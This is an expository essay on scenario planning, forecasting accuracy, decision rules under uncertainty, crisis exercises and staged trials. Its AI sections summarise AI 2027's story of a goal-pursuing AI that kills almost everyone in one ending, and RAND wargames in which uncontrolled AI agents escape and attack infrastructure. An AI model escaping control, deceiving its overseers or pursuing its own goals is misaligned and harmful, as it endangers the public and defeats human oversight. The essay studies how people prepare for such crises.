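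The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that real experts do this. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events over almost 20 years. When there were three possible outcomes, the experts did barely better than someone who gave each an equal chance. Tetlock called the better forecasters "foxes", who combine many ideas and distrust grand theories, and the worse ones "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere.

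Tetlock separately had experts work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Their probabilities for the alternative futures then added up to well over 100%. Foxes, the experts who drew on many ideas, made this error more than hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea. This was apparently because the habit of mind that helped foxes forecast also let them see how almost any of the stories might happen.

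If an expert's probabilities add up to 135%, for example, she can correct the total by dividing each one by 1.35. The corrected probabilities add up to 100% but may still be wrong, because imagining the futures may have raised her estimate most for the most vivid one.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

In 2011 a research agency of the American intelligence services started a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. The winning team, which included Tetlock, ran an experiment during the tournament, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). In the first year the team randomly assigned almost 1,600 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course lasted about 45 minutes.

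The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned them against incoherent stories and probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The probability course taught them to start with how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

Scenario training improved accuracy compared with no training (p < 0.001), and probability training improved it more than scenario training did (p = 0.026). A p-value of 0.026 means that if the two courses were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about one experiment in 40. The table gives average first-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. This version of the score adds the squared errors for every outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is still better.

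| How people forecast | When | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | First week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone | Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | First week | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| In teams | First week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams | Middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

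Scenario training seems to have helped mostly in a question's first week. By the middle weeks its benefit had almost disappeared, while people with probability training were still ahead. Perhaps listing possibilities is most useful before much news has arrived. This is only a pattern in the averages, and it would need its own test.

The ranking of the two courses is also less certain than it appears. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the first year, counting only people who had forecast on more than 30 questions. Among them, scenario training improved scores about as much as probability training did (11% and 10% over no training). But these groups had only 113 and 119 members, too few to detect a small difference reliably. Excluding less active forecasters also weakens the random assignment, because trained people attempted fewer questions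 than untrained ones. From the second year the team combined the two courses, so later results cannot show which was better.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of the taught principles they had used. Those who compared an event with similar past cases were more accurate, while thinking about "wildcards" and accidents made no clear difference. The forecasters chose which principles to use, so they may have used comparisons on questions where good ones were easy to find.

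These results are more encouraging than Tetlock's, probably because the scenario course taught people to check their probabilities as well as to imagine futures. They provide little evidence about scenario planning as Shell practised it, because the tournament questions stayed open for 102 days on average and no participant spent a day immersed in a story set decades ahead.

One forecasting question shows what a scenario can add to a good probability estimate. Forecasters were asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the past rate of such clashes, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death, and the question was resolved as a yes. Trained teams scored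 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so this result doesn't show that the teams were wrong. But a coastguard could have used a scenario about an arrest that turns violent to train its crews, even if it thought the event unlikely.

### Whether organisations end up better off

There is very little evidence that scenarios lead to better outcomes. Phadnis and colleagues cite one field study, by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis in 2001, in which firms that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But successful firms may have more money and time for planning, and the study's design cannot rule that out.

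Better evidence would be hard to collect. Firms rarely publish how they make strategy, and consultants run scenario exercises in such different ways that it is unclear which to compare. The result of a long-term decision also depends on many things besides how people reached it, such as wars and economic booms, so a company's success or failure may not show how well it planned.

Measuring whether scenarios help would also require many decisions. Suppose that half of all major investments succeed without scenarios and 60% succeed with them, which would be a large benefit. Researchers would need almost 400 investments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. The results could take 30 years for a railway or a port. The lack of evidence therefore does not show that scenarios fail, but supporters cannot claim that experience has proved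 they work.

### AI 2027 after its first year

Scenarios about AI are set nearer to the present. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company that uses AI agents to speed up its research. In early 2027 China steals one of its leading models, and by March the company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Later that year a more capable system starts pursuing its own goals, and the people in charge have to decide whether to slow down. In one ending they race on and AI eventually kills almost everyone, while in the other they stop and rebuild the system under closer supervision.

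AI 2027 is named after the single year its authors thought most likely for the events it describes. Their median dates were later, so the title doesn't mean that they thought those events would probably happen by 2027. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less has named the most likely year, but still thinks there is an 80% chance that the year is wrong.

In early 2026 the authors graded the part of the story set in 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the story's pace, and considered most of their other predictions on schedule. At a steady 65%, the superhuman programmer would arrive around March 2028, about 35 months after publication instead of 23. But the pace is unlikely to be steady if the authors are right that AI will increasingly speed up AI research.

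An error of one year in three is not bad for such a specific story, though the authors graded it themselves. The events of 2025 were also the easiest to predict, because most continued trends that were already visible. The grades provide some evidence about the speed of progress, but hardly any about stolen models, deceptive AI or either of the story's endings.

### What Britain had to change

The Government Office for Science revised its 2023 scenarios for 2030 after less than three years. It kept nearly all of the original uncertainties, so its experts seem to have chosen the right topics, but they were worse at judging how far each could move by 2030. The office cites METR's finding that the longest software tasks AI could complete with about a 50% success rate grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, though it cautions that these tasks are tidier than most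 office work. It also had to allow for cheap, capable Chinese models and for an American government that now put growth ahead of safety.

The slowest scenario, AI Disappoints, became Slow Burn because by 2026 AI seemed unlikely to disappoint outright. The office lowered the scenario's adoption score from 2 to 1 to represent the least use of AI it still considered plausible. AI Wild West became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1. The office's scale now starts from a higher level, so the lower scores do not mean that it expected less of AI than before.

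Another change corrected a mistake unrelated to recent events. In the scenario where AI replaces many workers, the office raised adoption from 3 to 5, because so many jobs could disappear only if a great many firms used AI. This was just as true in 2023, but the original team missed the mistake when it compared the outcomes in pairs to remove incoherent combinations.

The revision may also have removed a useful uncertainty about whether to trust the AI. Advanced AI on a Knife Edge had a safety score of 4 in 2023, and its successor, Take-Off, has a 1, which the office says reflects the scenario's themes more accurately. But officials may well have to decide how far to trust a very capable system that appears safe and that nobody can properly check. Readers of Take-Off don't get to practise that decision, because they already know that the system shouldn't be trusted.

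### Scenarios that change what happens

A published scenario can help bring about the future it describes. The best-documented example is a forecast, Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry adopted it as the baseline for its shared plans, and each firm believed it would fall behind if it did not match that pace. Sarma and colleagues recount that Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". They expect forecasts of AGI to work similarly, with optimistic ones attracting money and talent. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks, so many of them may make the same mistake at once.

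A scenario can also prevent what it describes. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident is 20% if nobody warns of it, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads people to take precautions that lower the chance by half a point. If a forecaster publishes 20%, the chance falls to 10% and her forecast is too high. If she publishes about 13%, the chance falls to about 13% and her forecast is accurate, but people are less safe than if she had published 20%. A forecaster who wants to prevent accidents should therefore not care only about accuracy.

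*AI 2027* could speed up AI development or slow it down. Its race between America and China might persuade each government that the other will not slow down, or its worse ending might persuade both to try slowing down. Nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone without it, so claims that it has already done either are guesses. The British scenarios should prevent some of what they describe if they work as intended. They leave out new action by the British government, and departments have used them to test policies. If a department reads Open Frontier and stops the crimes in it, the scenario will look wrong even though it was useful.

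For this reason, and because the scenarios in a set cannot all happen, many planners object to grading them as forecasts. The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios are not predictions, which is a fair reply to someone who complains that four of the five did not come true. But when the office gives Slow Burn the lowest level of adoption that it considers plausible for 2030, it makes a claim that events can refute. Readers who don't treat *AI 2027* as a forecast also can't use it as evidence that AGI will arrive in 2027.

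Sarma and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by asking conditional questions, such as how much later a capability would arrive if governments restricted investment. A planner could attach several of these questions to each scenario and record forecasters' answers in advance. Forecasters could then be graded on the questions whose conditions were met, without treating the whole scenario as a prediction.

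## Choosing and rehearsing actions across several scenarios

Planners who have a set of scenarios still have to choose a policy, and the policy that works best in one scenario often does badly in another. Under deep uncertainty, they need a way to choose that doesn't depend on a single agreed set of probabilities.

### Robustness and regret

A robust option does acceptably well in most scenarios. To find one, planners can set a minimum acceptable result and count the scenarios in which each option reaches it. They can also compare options by regret, which is the gap between an option's result in a scenario and the best result any option achieves there. Under the minimax regret rule, planners choose the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

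Suppose a government can let a new technology roll out fast, ban it, or stage the rollout, widening use in steps. The table gives invented payoffs in three futures, with regrets in brackets.

| Option | Benign future | Mixed future | Harmful future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rollout | 10 (0) | 2 (1) | −20 (20) | 20 |
| Ban | 0 (10) | 0 (3) | 0 (0) | 10 |
| Staged rollout | 7 (3) | 3 (0) | −4 (4) | 4 |

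Staging has the smallest maximum regret, so a government following the minimax regret rule would stage the rollout. If it looked only at the worst payoff of each option, it would choose the ban, which never results in a loss. Minimax regret also counts the benefits that a ban gives up.

If we add a catastrophic future in which fast rollout loses 1,000, staging loses 50 and a ban loses nothing, the largest regrets become 1,000 for fast rollout, 50 for staging and 10 for the ban. The rule therefore selects the ban, and it would do so whether the chance of catastrophe were one in ten or one in a billion.

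Whoever chooses the scenarios can therefore decide the policy. When a panel of experts drops a one-in-a-thousand future as implausible, it may be choosing staging over a ban without realising it. If the other three futures are equally likely, staging has a higher expected payoff than a ban as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 4%. Even a rough estimate helps, because the parties may be able to agree on whether the chance is above or below 4% even if they cannot agree on a figure.

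The result also depends on how much staging would lose in a catastrophe. If the early steps revealed the danger in time to keep the loss below 10, the rule would again favour staging. Whether a small trial can reveal a rare danger is partly a statistical question.

A stranger weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. In the three original futures, the government might have a further option of banning the technology and also spending heavily on defences against its use abroad, with payoffs of −15, −5 and 12. This option's largest regret is 25, so the government would reject it. But it raises the best result in the harmful future from 0 to 12, which raises staging's largest regret to 16 and the ban's to 12. Under this rule, the government would now choose the ban over staging, although the payoffs of both have not changed.

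Counting acceptable results avoids this problem, because planners judge each option on its own. But the count does not show how bad the failures are, so a loss of 50 counts the same as a loss of 1,000. The count also depends on the minimum result the government will accept. If it will accept any loss of up to 5, the ban passes in all four futures, staging in three and fast rollout in two. If it insists on a gain of at least 1, the ban passes in none.

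### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making, a method in which planners start with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails. They don't have to choose a few scenarios in advance.

The parties to the decision first agree on their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about. They don't have to agree on how likely each future is. Analysts then use a computer model to test each option in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions, and mark the runs in which the option fails to meet the goals.

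Next, analysts use software to look for simple conditions that the failures share, a step called scenario discovery. Suppose a water plan fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. The software finds that 180 futures combine low rainfall with fast population growth, and that the plan fails in 150 of them. This combination accounts for 75% of the failures, and the plan fails in 83% of the futures that have it. Low rainfall with fast population growth is therefore a scenario worth discussing, because this plan usually fails under those conditions.

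The parties then look for changes that would prevent those failures and run the improved plan through the same futures, a process they may repeat several times. Finally, they compare each version's cost with what it prevents, and ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be to justify the more expensive version. The Californian water agency that added a five-year review to its plan worked this way.

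This makes the choice of scenarios less arbitrary, but the analysts still choose the model and the range of each assumption. If no run includes a drought longer than ten years, even a thousand runs will not show what happens in a longer one. The method also needs a model good enough to trace an action to its consequences. Water engineers have such models for rivers and reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI agents might escape control or how governments would react.

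### Adaptive pathways and Dutch flood planning

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues focused on when to change plans. They worked on water management in the Rhine delta, where engineers build dykes and barriers to last for generations but don't know how fast the sea will rise.

Haasnoot and colleagues' method starts with the goals and the scenarios in which current policy would miss them. Planners list possible actions and work out each one's tipping point, the conditions under which it would stop being good enough. They then draw a map, like a metro map, showing which actions could follow when an earlier one reaches its tipping point. A route through the map is a pathway. Planners choose a pathway, take its first actions now, protect the later options they may need, and decide what to monitor and which values will trigger the next step.

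Suppose a set of drainage sluices can cope with 35 cm of sea-level rise. If the sea rises 5 mm a year, they will last 70 years, and if it rises 15 mm a year, they will last about 23. Planners can agree on this limit without agreeing on the rate. But if pumps take 15 years to build, work has to start at least 15 years before the sea reaches the limit. At 5 mm a year, that means starting when the sea has risen 27.5 cm, and at 15 mm a year, when it has risen only 12.5 cm. The sea level that should trigger construction therefore depends on the lead time and the rate of rise, so planners still need some forecast of the rate.

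The Dutch government uses this kind of planning in its Delta Programme for flood protection and fresh water. One of its decisions concerned the IJsselmeer, a large lake separated from the sea by a dam. Surplus water drains from the lake into the sea at low tide, so as the sea rises, the water has less time to drain. In 2008 a government commission advised letting the lake rise with the sea by up to 1.5 metres, which would have required stronger defences around the shore. In 2014 the programme decided instead to hold the winter level steady until 2050 and install pumps in the dam, leaving open a limited rise afterwards.

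The government can add pumps in steps, so it has less to lose if the sea rises slowly. But it has to keep open the option of raising the lake after 2050, which will cost much more if towns spread along the low shoreline in the meantime. The Dutch also review the programme's main decisions every six years. It is too early to know whether the pathways will protect the country better than a fixed plan would have, since most of the sea-level rise they address has yet to happen.

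### Planning capabilities for AI crises

For AI crises, planners lack both a good simulation model and an agreed quantity comparable to sea level. In capability-based planning, they instead imagine many different crises and work out what a government would need to do in each. Defence and emergency planners have used this approach for years. The British government's 2026 assessment, for example, covered 23 national response capabilities.

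Mengesha, Collins and colleagues tried the method on AI in a pilot published in August 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They point out that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 years. Officials can therefore exclude an AI crisis because it is too distant or because someone gave it a very low probability on little evidence.

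The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class it picked three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. For cyberattacks it asked whether somebody intended the harm, whether only a few actors had the necessary AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three questions would give eight scenarios per class, or 32 in all, but the team counts 28 in one place and 29 in another.

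Choosing scenarios this way makes it harder for planners to fill a library with whatever they already fear. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list. But their own set also leans towards disaster. When several scenarios fitted a combination, they preferred the more severe one, and most of their scenarios fit the British government's Take-Off future better than Slow Burn.

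They then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action and a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system. For each scenario, raters answered yes or no to whether the crisis creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. If there was a need, they also rated the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. The team could use these ratings to count the scenarios in which a capability satisfied each of five decision rules.

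| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly, and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

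A "no-regret" capability here can still involve regret in the sense used above, because another capability might have helped more. The team also calls its main rule "minimax" but does not calculate minimax regret.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed AI systems rose to 32%. The team suggests that if most rules give similar rankings, a government could start preparing before it settles how much risk to accept. However, some of the agreement was built in because the rules overlap. Any capability that passes the do-no-harm rule in a scenario also passes the no-regret rule, and any that passes the worst-case rule also passes the load-bearing rule.

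The ratings also suggest that governments could improvise more in a biological or cyber crisis than in a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, raters judged 12 of the 13 assessed capabilities to be indispensable. If they were right, a government that lacked one of the 12 might fail even if it had the other 11. But the ratings were yes-or-no, so they can't show whether those 11 would at least limit the damage.

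These results are illustrative. The team's own members did the rating, and they covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each. The team says its ranking is tentative. Rating all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would take a single rater 1,820 assessments, and checking whether other experts agreed would take more. The team also gives every scenario equal weight, so adding five more cyberattack scenarios would raise the rank of capabilities that help against cyberattacks. As with minimax regret, the choice of scenarios affects the answer even when nobody states a probability.

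Two of the team's proposals depend little on whether the numbers are right. A government could decide now which institution leads in each kind of AI crisis, and check whether the officials, companies and allies who would have to cooperate already know and trust one another. Both are cheap, and it is hard to think of a crisis in which either would do harm.

### RAND's AI games

A government that has chosen its plans can rehearse them in scenario exercises, also called tabletop exercises or wargames, in which people play roles and make decisions inside a scenario. RAND has run a long series of them about advanced AI. In the usual format, 10 to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A game takes two hours and needs no preparation. The players receive a briefing about a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss what to recommend, and then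 learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse. Notetakers record what the players argue about and which plans and capabilities they wish they had.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games that began in spring 2025. In the games, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

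The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they thought China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If they thought AI agents had escaped control, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. A government can't easily do both, so the players wanted a faster way to identify attackers. They also looked for robust options, actions that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

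*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action. Those more worried about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players' advice also depended on what they took AGI to mean, and differing definitions also make AGI forecasts hard to compare.

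*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of ten games, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers seven more games, in which China exploits American anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond.

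The economic games were less about emergencies. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026), players in nearly all of 26 games warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could help them. They also worried that income tax receipts would fall just as more people needed support. RAND has reported on another set of 26 games with five scenarios, but the two sets share a scenario and may share some games, so adding their totals could count some games twice. RAND says on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page that it has run hundreds of simulations.

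RAND took the format to Europe with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals carry out cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government. The ministers can put pressure on its developer until a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can download. Players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and wanted governments to agree beforehand on what would count as one.

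In these games, players repeatedly wanted the government to be able to examine AI systems without relying on the companies that make them. They also wanted plans written before a crisis, and working contacts with companies and allies.

### What a game can show

The games record players' judgements but don't test whether a response would work. Players in all four Robot Insurgency games wanted to shut down infected machines, but nobody shut down a real power network or tried to stop a real AI agent. Some players doubted that a coordinated shutdown was possible, and the game could not show whether they were right.

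RAND's designers also influence what players ask for. If the government in a scenario can't identify an attacker, players will probably want a better way to do so. If players make the same request in ten such games, that shows they react similarly to the scenario, but not that identification is the most valuable thing to fund. The players may also differ from the real decision-makers. In the Robot Insurgency games, 33 of the 50 players were analysts and 17 were current or former officials, and one group consisted of eleven analysts and one official.

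In later games, Smith and colleagues plan to give players some of the capabilities that players have asked for, such as rapid analysis of an attack, which could show whether these change people's decisions. To measure the effect, the researchers would need to assign groups at random and run many games. Even if eight of ten groups with rapid analysis chose to cooperate with China and four of ten without it did, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six if rapid analysis had no effect.

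A practical drill can test some things that a discussion can't. For example, a hospital can disconnect its AI systems for a day to find out whether its staff can work without them. Drills cost more than tabletop exercises and can cause harm themselves, so it makes sense to use a tabletop exercise to find the weak points and a drill to check the most important ones.

### AI companies' own exercises

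AI companies also rehearse for disasters, though little is public about how they do it. The main account is an Axios article of 9 October 2026, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026). It describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies preparing for the public and political reaction to a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many unnamed insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

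OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios and that it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* and Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* both rely on the Axios report, so they don't confirm it independently. Entrepreneur adds that Greg Notch, technology chief of the security company Expel, called a recent warning about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet "far-fetched".

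According to Axios, the planning focuses on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. Such an exercise may prepare a company for hearings without helping it stop an attack. OpenAI's statement suggests that its exercises are broader, but outsiders can't judge them without knowing who took part, what went wrong and what the company changed afterwards. Companies could publish what they changed without revealing much that would help an attacker.

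### Britain's pandemic rehearsals

British pandemic planning shows how a real crisis can differ from the one rehearsed. Pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but, as Mengesha and colleagues note, the preparations did not account for how easily people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. Preparing for influenza was sensible because it had caused the great pandemics of the previous century. Planners had also considered other new diseases, but they greatly underestimated how large an outbreak could be. In the mid-2010s, the public risk register described one that might infect several thousand people and kill up to 100. More than 200,000 people in Britain went on to die with Covid-19.

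In October 2016, more than 900 people from ministries, the health service and local emergency bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. The scenario began seven weeks into the outbreak, with up to half the population likely to fall ill and between 200,000 and 400,000 likely to die. This late start made it a good test of the response to overloaded hospitals and excess deaths, but the players could not practise stopping the disease early through border measures or mass testing and contact tracing.

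Officials had rehearsed something closer to Covid-19 a few months before. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, dealt with an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. Its recommendations included comparing quarantine with self-isolation for exposed people. But the government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was still for influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report (2024) that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

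That explains only part of the failure, because many of the lessons from Cygnus applied to either virus. Public Health England, which ran the exercise, reported that Britain's plans and capabilities were insufficient for a severe pandemic. Local officials had doubted that social care could cope if hospitals discharged patients to free beds. In spring 2020, hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients into care homes, many of them untested. The inquiry found that the government had left much of the work from its exercises unfinished, partly because it had moved officials to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

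Some of the work proved useful. After Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, which the government used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. The draft was a robust option, like better infection control in care homes, because it was worth having whichever virus came. Planners could have found more robust options by comparing the results of Cygnus and Alice and starting with the measures that helped in both. They would also have needed to give each measure an owner, a budget and a deadline, and to repeat the exercise to see whether anything had improved.

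## What a small real-world test can and cannot show

An exercise can only include dangers that somebody has thought of. To find the others, people usually have to use the technology. If they start small, they may discover a danger before it has hurt many people.

### What counts as a staged trial

In a staged trial, a city might allow ten driverless buses on one route for six months, study the accidents and complaints, and only then decide whether to allow fifty.

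A laboratory test gives engineers more control. On a closed track, they can make a dummy child run in front of a bus a thousand times, which they could never do on a street. But they still test only the situations they thought to set up.

A pilot meant to demonstrate success can look much like a staged trial. The bus company picks an easy route, sends its best engineers and invites the press. This may attract investors, but it reveals little about ordinary service. A city can tell the two apart by asking the company beforehand what results would make it stop, because a company that has no answer is running a demonstration.

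In a regulatory sandbox, firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, argues that such small experiments give regulators rapid feedback and limit the damage from failure. She also presents sandboxes as a way to boost innovation. A regulator that wants both to learn from a trial and to boost innovation may be reluctant to end one that is attracting investment.

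The management writer Dave Snowden recommends "safe-to-fail" probes for complex systems, which are several small experiments run at the same time and based on different or even contradictory ideas. The organisers expect some to fail. They expand the ones that go well and end the rest. A city that wants less traffic might try free buses in one district, parking charges in another and shared school runs in a third. Probes help people find out what to do, unlike a staged trial, which tests whether something they already want to do is safe. Snowden and Mary Boone's 2007 article on the idea in Harvard Business Review used examples from management and did not compare organisations that used probes with those that did not.

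### Conditions for learning safely

The worst possible result of a trial has to be one that people can tolerate. Starting small does not guarantee this. In 1859 an Australian landowner released about two dozen rabbits for hunting, and their descendants overran much of the continent. A trial of anything that can copy itself or spread needs a barrier to contain it as well as a small starting number.

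People also have to be able to observe the harm. If the city counts only crashes, it will not notice that elderly residents have stopped crossing the road because the buses frighten them.

A small test can inform the next step only if the effects appear before that step is taken. Cancers caused by asbestos usually appear decades after people breathe it in, so a two-year trial in a shipyard would have found almost none of them. Adding more workers would not have made up for the trial being too short.

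A trial should take place under conditions like those of full use. Ten buses running in dry weather, each with an engineer on board, may perform much better than a thousand unmonitored buses, some of which run in snow.

Finally, somebody must be able to stop the trial. The entrenchment that Collingridge described can begin during a trial, as the city sells its old buses and lets its drivers go. The city should decide beforehand who can end the trial and on what evidence, and keep enough of the old service to return to.

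Several of these conditions are among the 16 that the philosopher van de Poel (2015) lists in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He also says people should first use every other reasonable way to learn about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests.

### What it is worth to wait for information

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why it can be better to postpone a decision that nobody can undo. Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam. If it waits, it can still build the dam later, but if it builds now and then learns that the valley was worth more, it cannot get the valley back. Waiting therefore has a value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks, as long as it will learn something useful while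 it waits.

A trial can provide such information at a cost. Suppose that rolling out a technology has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 2,000. The expected value is 90 − 200, or −110, so a government that has to decide today should reject it.

Now suppose the government can run a trial that costs 5. If the technology is harmful, the trial detects this 80% of the time, and it never raises a false alarm. The government rolls out the technology only if the trial finds no harm. The government then loses 2,000 only if the technology is harmful and the trial misses the harm, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. The expected value is 90 − 40 − 5, or +45, so the technology is worth pursuing with the trial, although the government should have rejected it without one.

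This depends on how reliably the trial detects harm. At a detection rate of 57.5%, the expected value is zero, and below that the government would do better to abandon the technology without a trial. A poor trial can also lead to losses far greater than what the trial itself costs. If it detects the harm only 30% of the time and officials treat a clean result as permission to go ahead, the expected value is −55. If the original trial gave false alarms for half of all harmless technologies, its expected value would fall from 45 to zero.

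If the government can reverse its decision cheaply, it has less reason to wait. Suppose it could withdraw the technology as soon as harm appeared and lose only 50. An immediate rollout would then be worth 85, compared with 84 for a rollout after the trial, so the trial would not be worth its cost.

In practice, people are unlikely to know that a trial detects harm 80% of the time. But if the harm occurs at random, they can use statistics to calculate how often a trial of a given size will miss it.

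### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a technology causes harm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n uses without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore take 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate of harm after n uses without harm, and call this the rule of three.

After 300 uses without harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3/300, or 1%. If ten million uses follow, a 1% rate means 100,000 harmful events. The true number may be far lower, but the trial has not ruled out 100,000. A rate of one in 10,000 would go unnoticed in about 97% of such trials and then cause about 1,000 harmful events in the rollout. To bring the bound down to one in ten million, the trial would need 30 million uses without harm, three times as many as in the planned rollout.

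The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one trial in 20 would be free of harm. This doesn't make it 95% likely that the true rate is below 3/n, because that likelihood also depends on what people had reason to believe before the trial.

Small trials are much better at detecting common harms than rare ones. If a drug makes half of all patients ill, a five-patient trial will miss this only about 3% of the time.

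Widening use in steps also helps with rarer harms. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000, and after 300 uses the organisers allow 3,000 more, then 30,000 more, stopping if they find any harm. By the end of the third step, they have about a 96% chance of having seen at least one harmful event and should expect only about three in total. If they went straight from 300 uses to ten million without further checks, they should expect 1,000. But if each harm takes a year to appear and the steps are a month apart, the organisers will reach ten million uses before they learn anything.

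### How far driverless cars would have to drive

A small road test cannot show that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, because fatal crashes are rare for each mile driven. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

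Since even a very safe fleet will eventually kill someone, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars that sometimes cause deaths would need to drive in testing. Suppose the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. To have an 80% chance of showing they are safer, at 95% confidence, they would have to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars over 500 years. This assumes that the human death rate stays the same, but it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

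Crashes and injuries are more common than deaths, so developers can measure them with less driving. About 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the 100 cars could drive in two months, would show that driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. But a low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate. A driverless car might avoid most of the minor collisions that people cause and still fail to recognise a lorry lying on its side.

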